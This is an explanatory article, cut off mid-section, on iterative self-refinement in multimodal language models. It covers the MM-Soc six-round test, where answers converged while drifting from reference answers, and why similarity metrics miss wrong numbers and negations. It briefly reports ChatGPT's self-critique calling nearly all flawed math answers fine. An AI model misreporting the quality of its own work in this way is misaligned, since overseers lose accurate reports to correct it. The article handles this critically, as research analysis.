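# Iterative self-refinement in multimodal language models: convergence between rounds and drift from the ground truth

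## How a model refines its own answers

A multimodal language model takes images and text, and sometimes sound or video, and answers in text. In iterative self-refinement, the model answers a question, receives its answer back with the original image and question, and answers again, repeating this for several rounds. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, and it receives no new outside information. The method is appealing largely because it requires only computing time.

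*MM-Soc* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that a model could make its answers steadily more consistent by improving them itself, leaving people with less checking to do. But more consistent answers may not be more correct. In the paper's six-round test, successive answers grew more alike while moving away from the answers counted as correct.

### From an image to an answer

Most multimodal models have an encoder, a fusion module and a language model, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, set out. The encoder turns the image into numbers. In a common design that Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes, it cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 pixels on a side, and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the square contains. The fusion module brings these vectors into a form that the language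 model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$p(w_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

and the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The software usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Even then, answers vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result, and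 that order can depend on how many other users' requests are in the same batch. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is picked, and everything after that token may then differ.

How much a model's answers change between identical runs depends on the model and the task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked models whether face portraits were real photographs, and repeated some of the runs with identical prompts at temperature 0. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5%. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found more variation in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, where they screened home videos of young children with eight versions of a system built on Google's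 Gemini. Between repeated runs, also at temperature 0, 16 to 37% of the clips changed label. They note that a repeatable decision is useful only if it is also correct, so they count the clips that a system labels correctly in every run.

The second condition matters in practice. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite imagery, six leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, answered 226 questions three times each. Each model had between 11 and 28 questions with mixed results, meaning it got them right in only one or two of the three passes. Four of the six had even more questions on which they reached the wrong conclusion every time. Opus 5.5, for example, had 13 questions with mixed results and 20 that it never got right.

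### The loop

Write $M$ for the model and $y_t$ for its answer in round $t$. Then

$$y_1 = M(\text{image}, \text{question}), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(\text{image}, \text{question}, y_t).$$

A round is one pass of this loop. Round 1 gives the first answer, which is also what a user gets from a model that does not iterate. Because the model samples its output, the equals sign means "is one draw from", so running round 1 again could give a different $y_1$. The only new input in round 2 is the text of $y_1$, so any change in the answer comes either from sampling again or from how the model uses that text.

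In an invented example, a photograph shows a fruit stall, and the question is what the pears cost. The card in front of them has a handwritten price of 2.70, with a 7 that could be mistaken for a 1. In round 1 the model receives the photograph and the question and answers that the pears cost 2.70 a kilo. In round 2 it receives the photograph, the question and its first answer, with an instruction to improve the answer if it can. It now answers that, according to the handwritten card, the pears cost 2.10 a kilo. In round 3 its input includes the round 2 answer, which it returns with one word changed.

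Rounds 2 and 3 agree almost perfectly, and both are wrong. The test designer can tell because they have the reference answer, 2.70. A reference answer, often called the ground truth, is the text, label or box that a test treats as correct. Someone with only the model's three answers could not tell that the last two were wrong, because the same answers would be a successful correction if the card read 2.10.

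Reference answers also have faults. Jin and colleagues used texts written by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, as the reference image descriptions in their benchmark, so an answer could differ from the reference without being false. This is much more likely for a description of a meme and its social context than for a price on a card.

### Critique, revision and memory

In the fruit-stall case the model simply received its last answer and wrote another. This is plain regeneration, and it is the form that Jin and colleagues tested. The better-known form puts a critique between one answer and the next. It goes back to Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, who worked on text and code. The same model plays two parts, commenting on its answer under one prompt and rewriting the answer under another:

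$$f_t = M(\text{question}, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(\text{question}, y_t, f_t).$$

The prompts include worked examples that help the model write useful comments. For a slow program, a useful comment identifies the loop that wastes time and the formula that could replace it. The process stops after a set number of passes, at most four in these experiments, or when the comments indicate that no change is needed. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to images in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, with the same two stopping conditions. They call it convergence when the model finds nothing left to fix. Convergence can also mean that successive answers change less and less, which an observer can see without relying on the model's judgment. Neither kind of convergence implies that the answer is right.

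Self-Refine helped most on tasks with many acceptable outputs. In a comparison of dialogue replies, raters preferred GPT-4's refined version to its one-step version 74.6% of the time. The importance of the critique varied by task. Removing it from the loop, which left plain regeneration, cut ChatGPT's score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment from 43.2 to 0, but its score for speeding up programs only from 27.5 to 24.8.

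The procedure gained at most 0.2 points on mathematics problems. The critique was the weak spot, because ChatGPT's comment amounted to "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above five points. An image question with one right answer, such as the price of the pears, is closer to these problems than to a dialogue reply, which is judged by preference.

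Loops also differ in what they carry from one round to the next. The formulas above pass on only the latest answer, so anything it omits from earlier rounds is lost. In practice, Self-Refine added every previous answer and critique to the prompt so that the model could see its past mistakes and be less likely to repeat them. This makes the prompt longer with every round. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, instead removed the model's reasoning after each round and passed on only the finished solution. They warn that simply asking a model to try again can lose useful partial results, and that current models anchor on earlier answers, favoring them even when they are wrong. In one variant, the model had to explain the flaws in its solution before rewriting it. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this extra step raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini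 from 73.1% to 77.9% but barely changed that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 79.2% with the step and 78.8% without it.

A multimodal model can also receive its previous answer as a mark on the image. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), the model locates an object by predicting a box around it. After each prediction, software draws the box in red on the image. The next input includes the marked image, all the earlier reasoning, and an instruction to look for errors and give a corrected box. The model makes three predictions in total.

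### Feedback from outside

External feedback is information about the answer that the model did not produce itself, such as a person's correction, a tool's result or another model's verdict. If the stallholder objects that nobody sells pears that cheaply, round 3 has information that round 2 lacked. The red box is a borderline case, because the program that draws it shows where the coordinates fall but doesn't judge whether they are right. A reference answer becomes external feedback only if someone gives the model that answer or a score based on it. Testers normally withhold the reference answer.

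Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared refinement with and without test results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In one condition, the model received a summary of its previous attempt and tried again, up to five attempts in all. The average success rate rose from 68.2% for a single attempt to 69.3%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 73.0%. In the other condition, the summary also included whether the previous attempt had passed the task's automatic tests, and at the end the tests were used to select a successful attempt, if there was one. The success rate rose from 67.6% for a single attempt to 87.1%.

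Part of that jump comes from selection, since choosing among five attempts with a reliable test will beat a single attempt even if the model learns nothing from the results. In the same study, five independent attempts reached 82.0% when the tests were used only to pick a winner. The remaining five points are roughly what the model gained from building on earlier attempts and their test results.

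Outside feedback also helps only if the model can use it. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, every model did worse when it revised its answers based on its own comments than when it answered in a single pass. Comments from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B improved the answers of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but not those of the 1-billion version.

### Voting, longer reasoning and retraining

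Several other methods also spend extra computation on a model's own output, and their names overlap with self-refinement in confusing ways.

Voting over samples asks the model the same question several times from scratch and keeps the most common answer. In the fruit stall example, the model reads the card five times, each time without access to its other readings. Researchers call this self-consistency, meaning consistency between independent samples rather than between rounds. If four of the five readings give 2.70, the model tends toward 2.70 given only the photograph and the question. Agreement between rounds is weaker evidence of such a tendency, because a model that repeats its round 2 answer in round 3 had that answer in its input and may have copied it.

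Voting relies on what Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, call the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis, but the exceptions can be common. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models followed tangled paths through images and each reported a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, depending on the model. With so many possible sequences, coincidence cannot explain this agreement, and a vote among such runs can return the shared mistake.

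Longer reasoning happens within a single answer. Before it commits to a price, the model may write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought: find the pears, find the card, read the digits, check the 7. It can change course along the way, which looks much like refinement. In self-refinement, though, the model takes a finished answer as input and makes a new attempt. The two can overlap, because each round can contain a long chain of thought, and the red-box method fits all its predictions into one continuous text. Dividing the work into rounds can still change the result. When Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues allowed o3-mini the same total amount of reasoning on competition mathematics, it scored 76.9% with one long chain and 81.5% with several rounds.

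Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish self-refinement from self-improvement by what gets updated. Self-refinement turns a response $r_0$ into $r_1$ using the context $c$, so that $r_1 = R(r_0, c)$. Self-improvement turns a model $m_0$ into $m_1$ by training it on a dataset $D$ that the model helped to make, so that $m_1 = I(m_0, D)$. Self-improvement changes the model's weights, so it affects later answers to all users, while self-refinement affects only the answer to the current question.

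Other researchers use these terms differently, and Deng and colleagues note that the distinction is blurring. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) uses "self-refinement" for a cycle in which a model writes training examples about unlabeled images and then trains on them, which is self-improvement in the survey's sense. Self-refinement can also feed into self-improvement when refined answers become training data. The model would then be trained on any misread price that survived the last round.

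## The six-round experiment on social media images

Jin and colleagues looked for the pattern of the misread price card in real models. Their six-round test takes up one subsection of the paper that introduces MM-Soc, a benchmark that measures how well multimodal models handle material from social media. The test is one of two examples of how researchers might use the benchmark. Jin and colleagues gave "reducing the need for human oversight" as a motive for it.

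### The benchmark and its models

MM-Soc has ten tasks, which draw on five datasets of news articles, memes and YouTube videos.

| Task | Form of the answer | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in news | One of two labels | Collections built around the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop |
| Hate speech in memes | One of two labels | Human annotators |
| Humor, sarcasm and offensiveness in memes (three tasks) | One of two labels | Crowd workers |
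| Sentiment of memes | One of three labels | Crowd workers |
| Topics of YouTube videos | Tags from a fixed list | YouTube's own topic categories |
| Text printed on memes | The text itself | The meme datasets |
| Description of an image | Free text | GPT-4V |
| Description of its social context | Free text | GPT-4V |

These references deserve more trust on the words printed on a meme, which are a matter of fact, than on whether the meme is funny, which is a matter of opinion. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect the views of a hypothetical average Twitter user.

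The experiment used ten open models from four families, all from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2, InstructBLIP and LLaMA-Adapter-v2. It excluded commercial models, partly for privacy and partly because models such as Gemini rejected images of people and prompts about hate speech.

The models did badly. The main score for the classification tasks was macro F1, which gives every label equal weight, so a model gains little by always choosing the most common one. On offensiveness, the ten models averaged 0.402, and all of them scored below random guessing (0.493). On humor, eight of the ten scored below random guessing. On the PolitiFact articles, the best multimodal model, the larger LLaVA, scored 0.749, while DeBERTa, a far smaller text-only model trained on the task, scored 0.952.

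Some of the scores point to models that gave the same answer every time. Suppose a model puts one label on every item in a two-label task, and that label is right for a share $a$ of the items. Its F1 for the label it uses is $2a/(1+a)$ and its F1 for the other label is 0, so

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

One version of BLIP2 classified humor correctly for 22.4% of the memes, with a macro F1 of 0.183. The formula gives the same F1 for $a = 0.224$, so the model almost certainly gave every meme the same label. Such a model would hardly change its answers from round to round, so it would score very well on a test of consistency despite its low accuracy.

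Several models also struggled to follow instructions. The smallest BLIP2 answered in the requested format for only 21.2% of the PolitiFact articles and 11.2% of the GossipCop ones. A model that often fails to produce a label when asked would probably also struggle to reconsider its last answer when asked.

### The test and its numbers

The test ran six rounds of plain regeneration. From round 2 on, the input included the model's "prior responses", a phrase from Jin and colleagues that could mean only the latest answer or every earlier one.

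For the benchmark as a whole, Jin and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, capped answers at 256 tokens and averaged results over three runs. They describe no separate settings for the six-round test, so the models probably sampled the same way there.

The experiment used three measures to compare answers. BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context, sentence-embedding similarity compares a single vector for each text, and bigram similarity compares their surface wording. Identical texts score 1 on each measure.

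The answers settled quickly. The average BERTScore between answers was 0.699 for rounds 1 and 2, and 0.910 for rounds 2 and 3. More than 55% of the pairs from rounds 2 and 3 had an embedding similarity above 0.99, which usually means identical or nearly identical wording. Meanwhile, the average embedding similarity between the models' answers and the reference answers fell from 0.887 to 0.854.

These are the only results that Jin and colleagues give as numbers. A chart shows all three measures over the rounds, but they do not say which rounds the figures 0.887 and 0.854 come from (presumably the first and the last). They interpret the fall cautiously, as a sign of "a potential limitation" in keeping answers factually accurate. In the conclusion, they drop this caution and list the limits of models "in self-improving their accuracy" among the findings. However, the experiment measured similarity,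 and how much that shows about accuracy depends on which answers were averaged.

### What the averages could contain

Jin and colleagues do not name the models or the tasks in the six-round test. They sometimes refer to "the model", so the figures could come from one model or from all ten. Not knowing the tasks is a bigger problem, because these measures work very differently on a one-word label than on a 100-word description.

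Take the 55% of near-identical pairs. If a model chooses one of two labels with probability $p$ and answers twice without seeing its earlier answer, the two answers agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is never less than one half and reaches 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. Five of the ten tasks have two labels. If such tasks dominated the test, more than half the pairs could match even though the model made no use of its previous answer.

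The same 55% would be striking if the test covered only the description tasks. LLaVA's descriptions averaged 71 to 112 words, depending on the model and the task, and at temperature 1.0 a model is unlikely to write 70 nearly identical words twice unless it is copying from its input. The choice of model would still matter, because one of the InstructBLIP models described images in three words on average.

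The fall of 0.033 in reference similarity is equally hard to interpret. The two labels for news articles, "misinformation" and "not misinformation", differ by a single word, so a wrong label can be quite similar to the right one. Suppose, for illustration, that the test consisted only of such tasks and that a wrong label scored 0.7 against the reference. With accuracy $A$, the average similarity would be $0.7 + 0.3A$. The fall from 0.887 to 0.854 would then mean that the model's accuracy dropped from 62% to 51% over the loop, a serious loss. A starting accuracy of 62% is plausible, since the larger LLaVA averaged 64% on the six tasks that have two or three labels.

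With descriptions, the same 0.033 could come from a shorter text or a few changed adjectives, with every statement still true. Accuracy for each round would have separated the two cases for most of the benchmark, since Jin and colleagues had labels for seven of the ten tasks. They used those labels to score the models elsewhere in the paper but report no accuracy for any round of this test.

### GPT-4V's descriptions as the reference

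Jin and colleagues used GPT-4V, which they called a "strong teacher", to produce the references for the two description tasks. They asked it for a comprehensive account of the foreground, background, subjects, colors and textures, and of how various social groups might interpret the picture.

One example is a meme that sets a photograph of Elon Musk in 1999 beside a recent one. GPT-4V named Musk, described a modest office on the left and a sleek one on the right, and interpreted his fuller hair as a symbol of what money can buy. One of the tested models answered only that there were two men in black suits and hats. Another did much better, describing a bearded man in a suit standing next to a photo of himself from 20 years earlier. It also described the older photo as black and white, whereas GPT-4V described its colors as grays, browns and dull greens. At least one of them is wrong. If it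 is GPT-4V, the tested model's correct detail still lowers its similarity score.

A model might also start with a long, interpretive description like GPT-4V's and cut it over the rounds to two plain sentences. The description's similarity to the reference would probably fall, though the shorter text might contain fewer errors. Similarity could instead rise while errors increased, if each round added confident detail about a scene that the model had misread.

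The paper's second example gives a rough idea of how much GPT-4V's style affects the scores. Jin and colleagues trained the two LLaVA models further on data from all the tasks. When they used only the reference answers as training data, the smaller model's score for word overlap with GPT-4V's image descriptions fell from 0.260 to 0.253. When they added GPT-4V's explanations of each reference answer, the score rose to 0.289. Part of that gain may come from closer imitation of GPT-4V. But imitation is probably not the whole explanation, because the reference answers already included GPT-4V's descriptions, and training on them alone did not help.

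Training gave the models labels and explanations that they lacked, rather than only their own text as in the six rounds. On the YouTube tags, which have nothing to do with GPT-4V's prose style, training with the reference answers raised the smaller LLaVA's F1 from 0.068 to 0.209, and adding the explanations raised it to 0.494.

### The change of prompt and the missing baseline

Jin and colleagues list one prompt for each task, such as "Is the following meme humorous?", and do not give the wording for later rounds. The input in round 2 must at least have contained the earlier answer, and probably an instruction about what to do with it. Rounds 2 and 3 therefore had the same kind of input, which differed from that of round 1. This difference, apart from any effect of the model reconsidering its answer, could explain some of the rise in BERTScore from 0.699 to 0.910.

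Suppose a model describes a meme in round 1 and in every later round replies that its previous description is accurate. The replies in rounds 2 and 3 would be almost identical, so similarity between rounds would jump. They would also resemble the reference much less than the first description did, so similarity to the reference would drop. Both reported trends would appear without any change in the model's judgment of the image. But the drop would come all at once in round 2, and Jin and colleagues describe a gradual one, so this cannot fully explain the results either.

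A baseline of independent answers would have helped. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* recommends that studies of self-correction include related approaches as baselines, and the obvious one here is to ask the model the same question twice from scratch and measure how alike the answers are. If independent answers had also scored about 0.70 on BERTScore, the first answer would have had little visible influence on the second, whereas a score of 0.50 would have meant that the model was already relying on its first answer in round 2. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.910 in the next pair comes from the loop and how much from the model's ordinary tendency to repeat itself.

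Random sampling cannot explain the fall in reference similarity, though, because independent answers to an unchanged prompt have the same expected similarity to the reference in every round. Unless the fall is a fluke, either the earlier answers in the input or the new prompt caused it. Jin and colleagues do not report how many questions the test included, so a fluke is hard to rule out, although a steady decline over several rounds is less likely to be one than a single low value.

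There is fairly good evidence that the answers in this test grew more alike from round to round but, on average, did not grow more like the references. This weakens the case for relaxing oversight as answers stabilize, because similarity to the references was slipping at the same time. The test cannot show whether the answers became less accurate or why they stabilized, and it used models several generations older than those of 2026.

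### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the six-round test. Jin and colleagues called their procedure self-improvement, but Deng and colleagues reserve that term for retraining, so later papers on "self-improvement" in multimodal models often concern something else.

Research on revising answers without training has produced conflicting results. *Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (2024), a paper on vision-language models, describes the approach as simple and training-free but lists unreliable performance first among its shortcomings.

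*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), a more recent study, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, a different task from answering questions about images. It included the kind of check that the six-round test lacked. The researchers used blind comparisons to judge each new version against the one it replaced, rather than taking convergence as a sign of quality.

Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet converged in every run when the instruction was to improve the prompt. Opus's new versions won 7 of 10 comparisons and lost 1, and Sonnet's won 4 of 8 and lost 3. Grok-4 converged in none of its three runs, and 4 of its 20 changes were better than what they replaced, 4 were worse and 12 were indistinguishable. In this small sample, the models that converged also did better, but most of their wins came from the first change. Of the six later changes Opus and Sonnet made between them,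 two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable.

The first step was not reliable either. When a model started from an empty prompt, this step compared its default behavior with its behavior under a prompt it had written for itself. The self-written prompt did better in only 9 of 16 comparisons, and in neither of GPT-5.1's two.

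## How similarity between answers is measured

The similarity scores in the six-round experiment come from formulas that turn two texts into one number. A value near 1 means the texts are alike in the respect the formula compares, such as spelling, word order or topic. None of the formulas uses the image, so they can measure how closely an answer resembles the reference answer but not whether it is true.

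Four captions for the fruit-stall photograph illustrate the difference. The reference is "the pears cost 2.70 a kilo", and the paraphrase "a kilo of pears is 2.70" is also true. The near copies "the pears cost 2.10 a kilo" and "the pears do not cost 2.70 a kilo" are both false.

### Shared letters and words

A bigram is a pair of neighboring units, either letters or words. The simplest bigram measure counts the word pairs that two texts have in common:

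$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared bigrams}}{\text{bigrams in text 1} + \text{bigrams in text 2}}$$

The reference has five bigrams: "the pears", "pears cost", "cost 2.70", "2.70 a" and "a kilo". The caption with the wrong price keeps three of them and scores 6/10, or 0.60. The paraphrase keeps only "a kilo" and scores 0.20.

Jin and colleagues cite a finer definition, designed for comparing single words letter by letter. It lists the pairs of adjacent characters in each text, with an extra copy of the first character in front so that a text of $n$ characters has $n$ pairs, and aligns the two lists without reordering them. An identical pair scores one point and a pair with one matching character scores half a point. The similarity is the total divided by the number of pairs in the longer text. For "2.70" and "2.10", the first two pairs match fully and the last two match by half,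 which gives 3/4. In the whole caption, the wrong digit lowers the total by one point out of 26, so the near copy scores 0.96. The paraphrase scores 0.46.

ROUGE-L, which Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, devised for scoring summaries, drops the requirement that matching words be neighbors. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference $X$ of $m$ words and a candidate $Y$ of $n$ words,

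$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

Recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, precision $P$ is the share of the candidate that comes from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how heavily recall counts. With $\beta = 1$ the result is the F1 score. In Lin's example, where the reference is "police killed the gunman", the candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police", which swaps killer and victim, still scores 0.5.

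The caption with the wrong price shares five of six words with the reference, in order, so it scores 0.83. The paraphrase matches only two words in order, "pears" and "2.70", because it moves "a kilo" to the front. The negated caption contains every word of the reference in order, and its two extra words lower only its precision. Lin reports that the summarization contests of the time set $\beta$ so high that only recall mattered, and with that setting the negated caption gets a perfect score.

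Edit distance, counted here in words, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Normalized edit distance divides this count by the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. The answer with the wrong price differs from the reference by one substitution in six words, so its similarity is 0.83. The negation takes two insertions, and the longer text has eight words, so its similarity is 0.75. The paraphrase takes six edits, as many as replacing every word, so its similarity is 0.

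| Measure | Paraphrase (true) | Wrong price (false) | Negation (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter bigrams | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Word bigrams | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Normalized edit similarity, words | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The true caption comes last in every row. These measures reward copying, which suits a task like transcribing the words on a meme, where only one string is right. For a description, they penalize a legitimate choice of words more than a false statement.

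### Comparing token vectors: BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) addresses a problem with measures that match words, which can score a paraphrase lower than a sentence with a different meaning. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two such older measures, BLEU and METEOR, score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore compares vectors in place of words. A language model such as BERT, which Google built for analyzing text, converts each token into a vector that depends on the words around it, so "imported" and "foreign" get similar vectors in similar sentences. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each token in one text is then paired with the most similar token in the other. For a reference $x$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$,

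$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "cheap pears" and the candidate is "inexpensive pears today". In this invented example, the cosine similarity is 0.90 between "cheap" and "inexpensive", 0.95 between the two occurrences of "pears", and 0.40 between "today" and its best match. Recall is the average of the first two values, 0.925. Precision is the average of all three, 0.75, and F1 is 0.83. The paraphrase scores well, but the unsupported addition lowers precision.

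A wrong number still lowers the score only a little. A typical tokenizer splits 2.70 into "2", "." and "70", so the price caption has eight tokens, and the false version differs in one. If the seven unchanged tokens score 0.98 and the best match for "70" scores 0.80, the total is 0.96. Even if "70" matched nothing, the total would be 0.86, because every token has the same weight. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that counts rare tokens more, which would help if the wrong detail were a rare token.

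Cosines can run from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores cover a much smaller range. They recommend estimating a floor $b$, the average score of a million random pairs of unrelated sentences, and reporting $(F_1 - b)/(1 - b)$. If $b$ were 0.6 and the BERTScores from the six-round experiment were raw, the rise from 0.699 to 0.910 would become a rise from 0.25 to 0.78. Rescaling keeps the ranking of answers the same but widens the gaps between their scores. The floor may also depend on the text. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) compared unrelated sentences from two legal sources with a similar vocabulary, and no measure in the test consistently gave them the score of zero that they should get. According to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), two BERTScores are comparable only if they come from the same encoder, because the encoder supplies the vectors.

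### Comparing whole texts: sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding condenses a whole text into a single vector. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, obtained it by averaging BERT's token vectors, after further training on about a million sentence pairs that carry the labels "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

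Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. If $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees.

On seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for relatedness, the further training raised the average rank correlation between the cosine and the ratings from 0.55 for plain averaged BERT vectors to 0.75 for Sentence-BERT. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the cosine put the pairs in the same order as people did. An older method based on fixed word vectors reached 0.61, which was better than plain BERT.

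Those collections range from unrelated sentences to exact equivalents, so topic alone is enough to sort much of the mixture. In a refinement loop, all the answers concern the same image and question, so a measure has to distinguish between texts that already share a topic. A single vector for a 100-word description is poorly suited to detecting one wrong digit. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) lists long texts among the known difficulties of these measures, along with sentences of opposite meaning that are scored as similar.

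### Tests with negations and numbers

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how newer embedding models handle negation. One test compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated copy and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine models placed the negated copy closer to the headline than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight gave the negated copy a similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

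Cao then used software to negate the first sentence of every pair in a standard benchmark and compared the original sentence with both its negation and its partner. For pairs that people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer than the partner in 51.6% of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, the partner was closer only 77% of the time. These models therefore score a sentence and its negation as about as similar as two sentences that people consider roughly equivalent. Cao improved the results without retraining any model by giving more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, which shows that the vectors contain this information but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight.

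In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences that differ only in a number. Sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% revenue increase received a similarity score of 0.97. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). They attribute this to tokenization, since 3.56 is split into three tokens, while "4" and "40" match each other well.

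BERTScore was somewhat sensitive to the size of numerical errors. When Huang and colleagues randomly altered a number in one sentence and took the nearest and farthest variants, BERTScore ranked them correctly 92% of the time. This fell to 83% with rule-based edits, such as an added decimal or a shifted digit. When comparing two pairs based on different sentences, BERTScore identified the one with the smaller numerical gap 48% of the time on the rule-based edits, no better than guessing. An average over many questions involves this last kind of comparison, because each question has its own sentence and its own error. A version of BERT with extra training on financial text did no better.

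Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found a similar weakness in sentence embeddings. Their test pairs a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differ only in the number. The model passes if it places the right answer closer to the question. Thirteen embedding models averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing. For numbers with two decimal places, the format of a price, the average was 51%. This test is harder than noticing that two answers differ, because the model must also interpret "over 15%" correctly. Still, the results suggest that a high cosine similarity between an answer and a reference is almost no evidence that the figure in the answer is correct.

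### Agreement with human judges

The strongest evidence for similarity scores comes from averages that compare whole systems. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 16 systems that translated German into English, and its F1 score had a correlation of 0.999 with human judgments. BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, reached 0.971. When one system is plainly better than another, averaging thousands of crude scores ranks them correctly.

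Similarity is harder to measure for captions. *VCRScore* (2025) compared automatic measures with human scores and found low correlations for all of them. BLEU and ROUGE were among the worst, and BERTScore was among the best. For several captioning systems, the automatic measures gave nearly every caption a high score, while the human scores were much more spread out.

Similarity is even harder to measure between long descriptions. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate 500 detailed captions. The correlation with these ratings was 0.05 for CIDEr (which was made for short captions), 0.25 for ROUGE and 0.34 for BLEU. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected over 6,000 human verdicts on which of two captions was better. METEOR, the best of the older measures, agreed with the verdicts 57.6% of the time, slightly less than the rule "the longer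 caption wins" (58.5%). GPT-4o as the judge reached 62.8%, and people agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. The length rule also had the strongest biases for and against particular models, so it ranked models much less accurately than its agreement on single pairs suggests.

The success of the length rule matters for any test over several rounds, because refinement often changes how long an answer is.

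Judging whether an answer improved between rounds may be harder than judging its quality. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini et al., 2026), one model described a target picture and a second model drew it, with up to ten rounds of corrections. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, which had also written the descriptions, judged the drawings, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not taken part in the game. GPT-5.2's and Claude's ratings of how similar a drawing was to the target had a correlation of 0.76. They agreed 62% of the time on whether the last drawing was closer to the target than the first, with a Cohen's κ of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude and Qwen3-VL agreed at chance level. The best automated judge had only slight to fair agreement with human preferences. These are judgments of images, not texts, but the pattern would be expected if ratings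 mostly reflect how hard each picture is and differ much less between rounds of the same picture.

### Small steps that add up

Round-to-round similarity measures how close an answer is to the previous one, and reference similarity measures how close it is to a fixed reference text. Answers can therefore change less and less between rounds and still settle far from the reference.

Cosines make the steps look smaller than they are. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and six rounds have five steps. If all five go in the same direction, the angles add up:

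$$5 \times 8.1^\circ \approx 41^\circ, \qquad \cos 41^\circ \approx 0.76.$$

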